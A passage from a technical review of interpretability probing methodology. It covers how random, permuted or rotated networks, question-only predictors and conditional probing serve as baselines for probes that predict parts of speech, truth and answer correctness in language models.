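Training a network doesn't always make probes on it more accurate. With all the labels, probes on the LSTMs trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1% accuracy on parts of speech, slightly below the 93.8% for the untrained network. With 1% of the labels, they reached 84.2%, well above the untrained network's 79.5%. A study that uses only one amount of probe training data could therefore find higher accuracy for either network, depending on the amount.

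The architecture can also produce patterns that look learned. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from the untrained LSTM's first layer (93.7%) than from its second (90.5%), the same pattern that researchers had found in trained translation models.

### Different ways to randomize a network

"Untrained network" can refer to several baselines, each of which removes something different. The last baseline below isn't really untrained, but researchers list it with the others.

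| Baseline | What remains from training | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialization | Nothing | Whether anything the model learned helps the probe |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Each token's vector before any context | Whether the trained layers above the embeddings help |
| Permuted weights | The numbers in each weight matrix, in random order | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their size and spread |
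| Random rotation of the hidden states | Everything, in different coordinates | Whether the probe relies on individual entries |

A network can be fully reinitialized in more than one way. As one baseline, Heap and colleagues used the weights each Pythia model had before its first training step, which Pythia's developers had published. For another, they replaced every trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second network resembled the trained one more closely. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the size of a model's weights can change a lot in training, and their matched version keeps the final size. Researchers who report results for "random weights" should specify which kind they used.

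Keeping the trained embeddings can change the baseline enormously. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used both versions with BERT and a probe with one hidden layer:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random blocks, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Named entities | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Dependency parsing | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |

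Trained embeddings account for 82% of the difference between the fully random and trained networks on parts of speech, but only a third of it on dependency parsing. This makes sense, since knowing a word helps much more in predicting its part of speech than its grammatical parent. On parts of speech, the same trained model and probe can therefore beat an "untrained" network by 21 points or by 4, depending on whether that network is fully random or keeps the trained embeddings.

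These scores also depend on the probe. Cao and colleagues designed a probe to score high on a trained model and low on a random one. It works mainly by switching off parts of the model. At recognizing named entities, it scored 87.94 on the trained BERT and 30.83 on the fully random one. The gap was 57 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary probe. Researchers therefore have to use the same probe design, with the same tuning, on both networks.

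Random blocks can do more than pass words along. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers with random, frozen blocks learned a varied set of tasks when only their input and output embeddings were trained. Some also produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text. In the usual baseline, the embeddings were trained with different blocks, so they aren't adapted to the random ones. Even so, a network with untrained blocks may still compute something useful.

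Permuting the trained weights is a stricter version of drawing random weights with the same mean and variance, because it also preserves unusually large values. The researcher has to shuffle the individual numbers within each matrix, because reordering whole units, and the next layer's weights to match, would leave the network computing the same function. Even after this shuffle, each token has a consistent vector, so a probe can still memorize words.

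### Why rotation leaves a linear probe's score unchanged

A rotation multiplies every hidden state $h$ by the same matrix $M$, where $M^\top M = I$. All lengths and angles stay the same, but each entry of the new vector is a mixture of the old entries. If the probe's weights $w$ rotate in the same way, then

$$(Mw)\cdot(Mh) = w^\top M^\top M h = w\cdot h, \qquad \lVert Mw\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2$$

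For example, take $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (2, -1)$, which give a score of $6 - 1 = 5$. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the score is still $-1 + 6 = 5$. The squared length of the weights also stays at 5.

Logistic regression with L2 regularization finds the weights that minimize the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Every probe on the original states has a counterpart on the rotated states with the same predictions and the same penalty. So if the best weights are $\hat{w}$ before the rotation, they are $M\hat{w}$ after it, and every test question gets the same score. Ng (2004) gives the full proof in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. The argument also applies to the difference-of-averages probe that Cencerrado and colleagues used, because the averages rotate with the states.

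A linear probe with an L2 penalty and unstandardized inputs will therefore have the same AUROC on rotated states as on the original ones, apart from rounding, whether it detects the model's knowledge, the question's topic or nothing at all. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that rotating a transformer's internal vectors also leaves its outputs unchanged if its weights are adjusted to match.

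Rotation does matter for methods that treat entries individually, such as decision trees that split on one entry at a time and logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The exact result also no longer holds when the entries are standardized, as is common in probing. Kirin's correctness probes, for instance, standardize the features before reducing their number and fitting a logistic regression.

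Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. Without rotation, standardizing puts them on the same scale. After a 45-degree rotation, each new entry mixes the two equally and has a standard deviation of about 71, so standardizing divides both by 71 and leaves the original imbalance in place. If the useful signal was in the smaller entry, the probe now needs weights about 71 times larger to use it, and the penalty on large weights discourages that. A change in score after rotation may therefore come from the preprocessing rather than from any special role of the individual entries.

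Ng also proves that, in the worst case, a learner that is indifferent to rotation needs a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of entries, even when a single entry determines the label. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. If a correctness signal were in one entry out of 4,096, an L2 probe trained on a few hundred questions could miss it.

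### Testing against 100 random networks

One or two random networks may be enough only when the gap between the trained and random networks is large. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis didn't correct for the huge number of regions it checked.

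The test calculates its p-value the same way as the shuffled-label control, but with random networks in place of shuffles. The paper reports three experiments with 100 random networks each.

The first used a linear probe to predict whether a film review was positive from BERT's hidden states, averaged over the text, with 1,000 sentences for training and testing. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but its results weren't distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained model at each layer. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

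This design probably favours the random networks. Averaging a random network's states over a sentence gives something close to a list of the sentence's words, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of whether a review is positive or negative. A task that depends on how the words fit together would be harder for them.

In the second experiment, logistic regression predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. The trained BERT's accuracy peaked in its middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. *The Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. A null result means that the test found no reliable improvement over the random networks, but the trained and random networks may both score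 well.

In the third experiment, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states that Pythia-160m, a small language model, produced for their names. This time, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. From the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R-squared of about 0.45). After the random blocks, R-squared fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. It was slightly higher with the trained blocks, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random-network baseline.

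An advantage of 25 standard deviations is reliable, but it may still be small. Random networks with the same embeddings have scores very similar to one another, so even a small improvement can be many standard deviations above their average.

The 0.45 also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The embeddings are part of the trained model, so if they place Lyon near Marseille, the model learned that. Subtracting the embeddings' score makes sense when testing whether the later layers compute something about geography. But it removes some of the best evidence that the model has learned where places are, so full reinitialization is the fairer comparison for that claim.

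The paper recommends that researchers report which baseline they chose, because each tests something different. For finer comparisons, it suggests reinitializing a single block to test what that block contributes, or using checkpoints from partway through training, which can show when a signal appears. It also suggests random rotation, which takes little compute because it needs no new pass through the model. But for the unstandardized L2 probe above, every rotated copy would tie with the original, so the p-value would be 1 however strong the signal was.

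The p-value also accounts only for chance in drawing the random weights, because the test questions stay the same throughout. If the trained model happened to do well on 100 particular questions, adding more random networks wouldn't reveal it. The researcher still needs an interval that reflects the choice of questions, for example from resampling them. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, since a model can clear it without working in the way a researcher claims.

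### When random networks fail

Probes on random networks score well partly because they can memorize. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) used a random-weight control with a method that trains no classifier. They ran single tokens through a model and kept only the sign of each entry in the hidden state. For a concept such as "animal", they took up to 50 example words and looked for entries whose sign was usually the same for those words but less often for the rest of the vocabulary. An entry that doesn't separate the concept scores 0.5, and their threshold for calling a concept detectable was 0.75.

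They repeated the search on one randomly initialized copy of each of three models:

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Detectable with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A search for concepts that used no example words found none in versions of Qwen and Gemma with random weights. In the random-weight version of Mistral, it found one group of words, including "widely", "itched" and "installed", which Nalagatla and colleagues describe as incoherent.

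The paper attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to similarity between the input embeddings. Selection may be a simpler explanation. With thousands of entries to choose from, some will separate any set of words fairly well by luck. When the trained models were tested on random sets of 50 words, the scores reached about 0.63 to 0.65, higher than those of the random Qwen and Gemma networks on real concepts. This comparison is only rough, because the paper's main results give the trained models higher scores than this control does, which suggests that the two were calculated differently.

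A difference in method helps explain the contrast with Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. A trained probe can memorize each word's tag separately, but counting signs works only if the words in a group already share something in the hidden states, and in a random network they don't. The control is therefore good evidence that these shared signs come from training, though it doesn't show that a probe with its own trained weights would also fail on the same random states.

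In the same study, Nalagatla and colleagues found a pattern that training did not create. When they plotted all the entries of a hidden state from layer to layer, they saw a lattice that widened with depth and looked the same for every prompt. The random networks had a lattice too, though training changed its internal structure, making it denser in some places and less symmetric. Without this comparison, the lattice could easily have passed for something the model had learned.

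## Whether untrained networks are a fair test for truth and correctness

Probes on networks with random weights can tag parts of speech well because these networks preserve enough word identity, but the probes do badly at predicting whether a statement is true. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and ran it on short statements such as "The salmon is a fish." They trained four kinds of probe on the final token's hidden state at layer 12, using 70% of the statements, and tested the probes on the rest.

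On the untrained network, logistic regression and a support vector machine (a linear probe that looks for the boundary with the widest margin) both scored an AUROC of 0.50. A probe with three hidden layers scored 0.52, and the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.58. On the trained network, all four scored 1.0. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves, so it must come from the model's training.

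*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), which uses the same collection of statements, lists 164 about animals, so the test set had only about 49. With that few statements, the AUROC from guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.083, so 0.58 is within one standard deviation of chance. A probe on a random network could easily have produced these scores if its true AUROC were 0.60, but not if it were 1.0.

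So training clearly matters for judging these statements. But a random network might not stay near 0.50 on correctness labels, because the statements have a property that those labels usually lack.

### The shuffled LLaMA

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used a different kind of random network. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Marks took statements about which country a city is in, and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the trained LLaMA-2-13B classified almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although the model has no obvious use for that fact.

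A large network might produce such combinations by accident as it mixes its inputs through many layers. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices and trained the probes again. From the results, Marks concluded that the combinations were not accidental.

Some probes on the shuffled network were less than 50% accurate. Marks suggested that fitting a probe to the statements' truth labels on this network was probably like fitting it to random data, and that the low scores came from splitting a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India and five are true. If the training set contains all five true statements and three false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned that statements about India tend to be true then gets both wrong.

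### Why balanced statements defeat a random network

In a random network, the hidden state at the end of a statement is roughly a sum of separate contributions from its words. For an animal $x$ and a class $y$, a linear probe's score is then

$$s(x,y) \approx \alpha_x + \beta_y + \gamma$$

where $\alpha_x$ depends only on the animal, $\beta_y$ only on the class, and $\gamma$ is the same for every statement. Take two true statements, that the salmon is a fish and that the sparrow is a bird, and two false ones with the classes swapped. Each animal and each class appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so

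$$s(\text{salmon, fish}) + s(\text{sparrow, bird}) = s(\text{salmon, bird}) + s(\text{sparrow, fish})$$

The two true statements' scores add up to the same total as the two false statements' scores, so the probe can't score both true statements above both false ones. If a true statement has the highest score, the other true statement must have the lowest. The probe therefore gets half of the four true-false comparisons right whatever its weights, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

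Real random layers also mix words nonlinearly, so the hidden state may encode the specific combination of "salmon" and "fish". A probe can memorize that this combination is true, but that doesn't help it judge whether a trout is a fish, because a random network gives "trout" and "salmon" unrelated vectors.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) applies the same four-statement argument to a small one-layer transformer, then shows how training can get around it. After training, the contributions of a subject and its attribute partly cancel when they match, so true statements have shorter vectors. Layer normalization rescales all vectors to the same length, so the parts that true and false statements share become larger in the true ones, and a linear probe can detect this difference. In a random network, nothing connects "salmon" to "fish", so their contributions don't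 cancel in this way.

The paper also followed a real model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. A probe predicted whether the earlier statements in a prompt were all true or all false. Its AUROC was 0.383 before training, 0.467 after 1,000 steps and 0.831 at the end. The first score may be below 0.5 for the reason Marks gave. The paper found no evidence that normalization itself creates the truth signal in this model. Instead, the signal builds up gradually over many layers.

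*Truth is Universal* (2024) collected the statement sets from several earlier papers and extended them. Most sets have a single topic and a fixed template, but they still need careful balancing. For example, China has so many large cities that Marks had to make sure a probe couldn't use the word "China" as a sign that a statement was true.

A probe on an untrained network does much better when individual words in the input help predict the label. *Learning to Read Out* probed untrained Pythia models on tasks that involve comparing two numbers, and the probes scored 0.86 to 0.89. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and test data, but individual numbers did. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number and combine the values, without the network representing the comparison.

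### Correctness labels are rarely balanced

Correct and incorrect answers are not balanced within each topic, because a model's success rate differs between topics. A probe on a random network can learn to recognize a topic from its words, which gives it some information about whether the answer is correct.

The score available from topic alone is easy to work out. Take two questions at random, from topics with success rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, where $p_i$ is higher. The model gets only the first right with probability $p_i(1-p_j)$, and a probe that knows the success rates ranks that pair properly. It gets only the second right with probability $p_j(1-p_i)$, and the probe ranks that pair wrongly. The difference between the two probabilities is $p_i - p_j$. Averaging over all pairs and dividing by the chance that exactly one answer is right gives

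$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p_i - p_j|}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the overall success rate. With the earlier geography and wrestling questions, at 80% and 20%, this is 0.80. Two equally common topics at 70% and 50% still give 0.60. The formula also covers the animal statements: if half of the statements about every animal are true, and half of those with every class word, the differences are zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

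A random network could do better than this if particular words predict success within a topic. It could do worse if there are many topics and their words rarely recur, or if the probe has too few labelled questions to learn them.

Prompt format can also help a probe on an untrained network predict correctness. In the earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted success better than chance. A linear probe can probably read length from a random network's activations. The network's attention is roughly even, so an opening token that is the same in every prompt makes up about $1/n$ of the average over $n$ tokens, and the probe can read that share.

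Format doesn't predict correctness in every dataset. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tested several simple properties on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, including prompt length, answer length, final punctuation and the number of digits in the output. Each had an AUROC near chance or was weakly related to correctness in the wrong direction. A random network would have to rely on the words of these questions to predict correctness.

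### No direct test on correctness labels

No published study appears to have trained a probe on an untrained network to predict whether a trained model's answers are correct. Ashuach and colleagues show a bar called "Random" in one comparison, but it probably represents guessing, because they don't list an untrained network among their probe sources.

Word counts give a rough idea of what such a study might find, since a random network's hidden state is something like a scrambled, compressed word count. In one of Kirin's tests on logic puzzles, a classifier using weighted word counts from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.758 for the hidden states. A random network might score about 0.64 on this test. It could also score lower, because each word in a long text contributes little to the final state.

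Bao and colleagues came fairly close to running the missing experiment. They trained truth probes on the factual statements and then applied them to Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to TriviaQA questions, sampling 20 answers per question. The model got 55% of the answers right. The support vector machine accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were right, so only about 20% of the rejected ones were. But they ran their random-weight test only on the animal statements.

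In this design, the probe never trains on the model's successes and failures, so it can't take the shortcut of learning from a grader's labels which trivia topics the model is bad at. It may still respond to how familiar or plausible an answer looks.

### What a gain over a random network can mean

If a correctness probe does better on the trained model than on random networks, training has made the label easier to predict. But a trained model also represents the question much better than a random one. Its activations can encode that two differently worded problems both need calculus, or that a name belongs to an obscure person. A probe can use that information to predict failure even if the model doesn't represent how likely it is to answer correctly.

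Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same hidden states, taken before the model answered, to predict both how difficult people find a maths problem and how often the model solves it. Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when they match perfectly, were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The trained states therefore contain a strong signal of general difficulty, and a correctness probe that used it would probably beat a random network easily.

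Training can also make surface cues easier for a probe to read. Marks gives the example of a film review followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive." A probe could often predict whether that sentence is correct from whether "great" and "positive" are both present or both absent. A random network doesn't make this combination easy to read, but a trained one might, and the probe would then appear to have found a truth signal.

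Even a perfect score on the animal statements could come from detecting word associations rather than truth. A probe that detects only that "salmon" and "fish" go together would score 1.0 on the affirmative statements, beating any random network, but would rank false negated statements above true ones. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted. The probes did better than chance on four of six topics for Llama 3.1 8B and on none for Llama-2-7B.

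Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on other trained models mostly matched self-probes on the full test sets. Unlike an untrained network, those models had also learned to read questions.

### What a complete comparison would include

The missing experiment would take much less compute than training a model. It should use the same training and test split for every network, as *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* does for brain recordings. In that paper, one model scored 0.767 with trained weights at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, and averaged 0.574 over three sets of random weights. Another model scored 0.836 with trained weights and 0.835 with random weights at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, but the random score comes from only one network.

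The comparison needs more random networks if their scores vary more. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most (0.857 against 0.741). If the scores are normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 implies a standard deviation of about 0.027. Averaging the scores of five random networks would reduce it to about 0.012, which is small enough to interpret a gap of 0.05 but not one of 0.01. The variation may differ for language models.

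The comparison should also include untrained networks with and without the trained token embeddings, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. If the embeddings encode whether a name is famous, a probe on the network that keeps them will predict correctness better than a probe on a fully random one. That advantage comes from training, but it doesn't depend on any computation to recall facts about the person.

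Each network's probe also needs its own tuning. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 because it separated true from false statements best in the *trained* model. The scale of the hidden states can also differ between networks. In a network with small random weights, the final token's own vector may dominate the state, and that token is often the same in every prompt. A weight penalty that suits the trained model could then suppress the small variation that is useful to the probe. This hardly matters for balanced statements, because a linear probe can find so little in a random network anyway, but on correctness labels it could exaggerate the trained model's advantage. A fair comparison would standardize the inputs and choose the layer and penalty separately for each network, using only training data.

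The number of labelled questions should vary too, since Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks fell much further behind trained ones when labels were scarce. Scarce labels don't always have this effect. When *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* cut the labels to 10%, the gap moved in the trained network's favour by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in 3 of those 5 the trained network still wasn't ahead.

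Checkpoints from early in training would make a harder baseline than random weights. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) probed OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, for the truth of statements. With a million labels, the probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the released model. For correctness, the labels would still come from the finished model and the hidden states from the checkpoint. The Pythia-6.9B checkpoint at 3,000 steps completed 24% of the facts tested, compared with 88% at the end of training. Such a checkpoint has learned something about language but can recall few facts, so it would be a closer match for the finished model. However, later training improves both reading and recall, so either could explain why a probe does better on the finished model than on the checkpoint.

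## Predicting correctness from the question alone

Developers rarely publish partly trained checkpoints, so a question-only predictor is usually a more practical baseline. The usual design, which Cencerrado and colleagues used, is a classifier trained on question vectors from a separate text encoder.

The classifier is trained on whether the target model answered each question correctly, so it can learn, for example, that the model is bad at history. It has no access to the model's hidden states, so it can't use any sign in them that the model has failed to recall a particular fact.

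Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use this baseline to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the question. Their encoder, Sentence-BERT, has 22.7 million parameters, and their main target, LLaMA-3-8B, is about 350 times larger. They train a small neural network on the encoder's vectors and another of the same design on LLaMA's hidden states just before the answer begins. They subtract the first network's AUROC from the second's and treat the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

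### What the question gives away

Some popular datasets make correctness easy to predict for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. One question in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A predictor can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong. The type of question also helps predict correctness. In Mintaka, another factual dataset, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of the questions with numeric answers.

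SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models know what they don't know, is an extreme case. It labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. Seo and colleagues point out that these labels don't depend on the model, so sorting the questions takes only reading comprehension.

Their question-only predictor had AUROCs from about 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets, with the highest on ParaRel. They also tested it on new topics to make shortcuts less useful. For ParaRel, they trained on 15 topics and tested on 16 others. For Explain, their own dataset of prompts such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'", they trained on books, films, music and sport, and tested on history, geography, politics and video games.

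| Dataset | Question alone | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 |
| Explain, same topics | 0.6940 | 0.8468 | 0.1528 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.6189 | 0.6855 | 0.0666 |

The first row shows that a high score on ParaRel is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA scores 0.83, and using LLaMA's hidden states raises the score by only 0.06.

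In the second row, which tests on new topics, the difference doubles because the question-only score falls by 0.25 while the probe's AUROC falls by 0.18. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes make more use of information about the model when the question offers fewer shortcuts. But both ParaRel rows appear to use the same training questions, so the probe is probably the same too and didn't start using different information when the test questions changed.

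On Explain, the hidden states' lead shrinks by more than half instead. Much of that lead may have come from fine distinctions within the training topics, such as between kinds of film, that a small encoder misses and that don't help predict answers about politics. The model's own signal may also lie along a different direction in each topic, or the probe may have done worse because it had only half as many topics to learn from.

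Seo and colleagues also tested a signal that can carry much less information about the question. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average had an AUROC of 0.7312 on ParaRel's new topics, higher than the hidden-state probe's, but 0.6923 on the original topics, well below the question-only predictor's. One would expect this pattern from a signal that doesn't rely on topic, although a model's confidence could still vary with how famous the subject is.

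### AUROCs don't add up

The subtraction assumes that a probe's score is the sum of a part from the question and a part from the model. This can't be true of AUROC, because guessing scores 0.5, so two useless sources would add up to a perfect 1.0. The assumption also fails when scores are measured as improvements over 0.5.

Suppose the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, and a signal from the model alone also gives 0.80. Each improves on guessing by 0.30, but together they can't reach 1.10. How well they do together depends on how much they overlap. For a simple case, assume that each source gives a normally distributed score with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers, and that the two scores are independent once the label is known. The best combination then has

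$$z(A_{\text{both}})^2 = z(A_{\text{question}})^2 + z(A_{\text{model}})^2$$

where $z(A)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $A$. Two sources at 0.80 combine to give about 0.88. Subtracting the question's score leaves 0.08 for the model's signal, although that signal would score 0.80 by itself. If the question alone gave only 0.58, the same model signal would raise the score by about 0.23.

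So the difference depends on how good the question-only predictor is, even when the model's signal stays the same. For ParaRel, solving the formula for the model's signal gives an AUROC of about 0.78 on the original topics and 0.69 on the new ones, so by this calculation the signal is weaker on the new topics, although the difference in AUROC doubled. For Explain, the signal's AUROC falls from about 0.81 to 0.65. These estimates aren't reliable, since real signals overlap and the hidden states may not contain everything in the encoder's vectors. But they show that the sizes of the differences in the table aren't comparable between rows.

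Seo and colleagues justify the subtraction with Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A Shapley value is a contributor's average effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. Seo and colleagues use only the order that adds the question first, which credits the question with anything that both sources predict. In the example with two sources at 0.80, the model's signal contributes 0.08 if added second and 0.30 if added first, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.19.

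Accounting for the question first is reasonable when the aim is to measure what hidden states add beyond it. However, the remaining difference doesn't measure how self-aware the model is. A model that fails mostly on obscure questions could represent those failures perfectly and still have a small difference, because the obscurity is also visible in the question.

### Joining the hidden states to the baseline

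Another problem with subtraction is that it compares two separate probes. Hewitt and colleagues call this "baselined probing" and show how it can miss information that the hidden states add. For example, hidden states might encode a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. A baseline probe given only the word will be right far more often than a probe on those hidden states, because most words have one usual tag. The subtraction then gives a negative number, although the hidden states contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

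Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline's vector $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\text{Perf}$ is the probe's performance on held-out data, and the brackets denote concatenation. The second probe gets zeros in place of the hidden state. Hidden states no longer need to duplicate the information in $B$, and duplicating it doesn't raise their score.

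In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word embeddings, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues instead found that the information already available in the word embeddings fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and the sentiment of film reviews, the two methods showed the same trends across layers.

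For a correctness probe, $B$ would be the encoder's vector for the question. If the hidden states contain only the independent model signal from the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.80, and a question-only predictor also scores 0.80, subtracting one score from the other gives zero. Conditional probing gives 0.08, which correctly measures what the hidden states add.

The gain still isn't on a fixed scale, because it also depends on how much the baseline can be improved on. A gain of zero means only that this kind of probe extracts nothing from the hidden states that it couldn't get from $B$. The hidden states may still contain information that the probe can't extract.

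### The looped-model study

In a study first posted in July 2026 and rewritten in November, Kirin joined hidden states to a baseline in this way. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, running the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe takes 24,576 numbers as input, 2,048 from each of three layers on each of the four passes.

The first test used logic puzzles and the first 48 tokens of each response, excluding responses that had already stated an answer by then. The hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the baseline, which used the log-probabilities of the same tokens. This gap overstates the gain from hidden states because the baseline contained nothing about the question. Kirin found that prompt length and the number of proof steps the puzzle needs were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.686.

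Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 new puzzles, with the analysis fixed in advance. This test added six facts about the question to the baseline: the prompt's length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. Nobody would know the correct option for a new question, but Kirin included it because a probe can partly read it from the hidden states. A separate test used school maths problems from GSM8K, with similar facts about each problem and the first 96 tokens.

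| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (-0.006 to 0.109) |
| Puzzles: the same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |
| GSM8K: log-probabilities and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (-0.039 to 0.156) |

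In the first row, adding the hidden states to the baseline improves the score by about 0.05, so the two probably predict partly different things. Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden states' score would give only 0.002 and suggest that the hidden states add nothing. The evidence for the gain is borderline, because the interval excluded zero in only 16 of 31 ways of breaking ties when dividing the questions into folds. The gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064 across all 31.

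The second row gives the result for a probe that runs before the model writes anything. Adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt raised the AUROC by only 0.026 over the question features alone, with an interval from -0.010 to 0.058. For these puzzles, such a probe has little measurable advantage over a few simple facts about the question.

Facts about the question can't explain the probe's within-question AUROC of 0.740. But the interval was wide, from 0.636 to 0.831, and the 73 pairs came from only 43 questions. For a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the AUROC was 0.57 on 102 pairs, with an interval that included 0.5. This is decent evidence of a signal beyond question difficulty in one model on one kind of task, but there is little evidence yet for other models or tasks.

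### When the baseline drowns

A probe that joins surface features with hidden dimensions can lose most of the surface features, a problem Kirin found only after several versions of the paper. The joint probe first standardized all its inputs, so that each varied by the same amount. It then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many inputs with fewer combinations that keep most of their variation. A handful of surface features make up a tiny share of the total variation next to 24,576 hidden dimensions, so PCA mostly discarded them. In one dataset, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight.

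As a result, the joint probe was effectively a hidden-state probe. In the first puzzle test, it scored 0.758, the same as the hidden states alone. Its gain of 0.243 over the baseline was therefore the hidden-state score minus the baseline score (0.758 − 0.515), which is the plain subtraction the joint design was meant to avoid.

This mistake can hide a real gain as well as inflate one. If Kirin had used the old joint probe with the stronger baseline in the second test, the probe would have scored about 0.683, and the gain would have been close to zero instead of 0.053. The fix was to compress only the hidden states and add the surface features afterwards. If a joint probe's score matches that of the hidden states alone to three decimal places, the joint probe has probably lost the baseline features.

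### What a small encoder misses

Conditional probing shares the other weakness of Seo and colleagues' method. If the hidden states contain information about the question that the baseline misses, conditional probing counts it as information about the model.

Seo and colleagues argue that Sentence-BERT captures simple properties such as topic about as well as LLaMA does, and that it is too small to store many facts, so its knowledge should be unrelated to LLaMA's. These assumptions are in tension, because an encoder that stores few facts also has little information about which facts are obscure. This matters for Explain, where every prompt has the same wording except for the name. Sentence-BERT's embedding probably reflects that Simone Biles is an athlete but not how much people have written about her. Any large language model could estimate that reasonably well, and so could a sports fan.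 Fame is therefore information about the question, but the subtraction would count it as LLaMA's self-awareness.

The simplest baselines miss much more of the information in the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network predicted success from prompt length no better than logistic regression did, because a single number contains little to learn from. The dataset mixes easy, medium and hard programming tasks, and a predictor that could infer the difficulty from the task text would probably score much higher.

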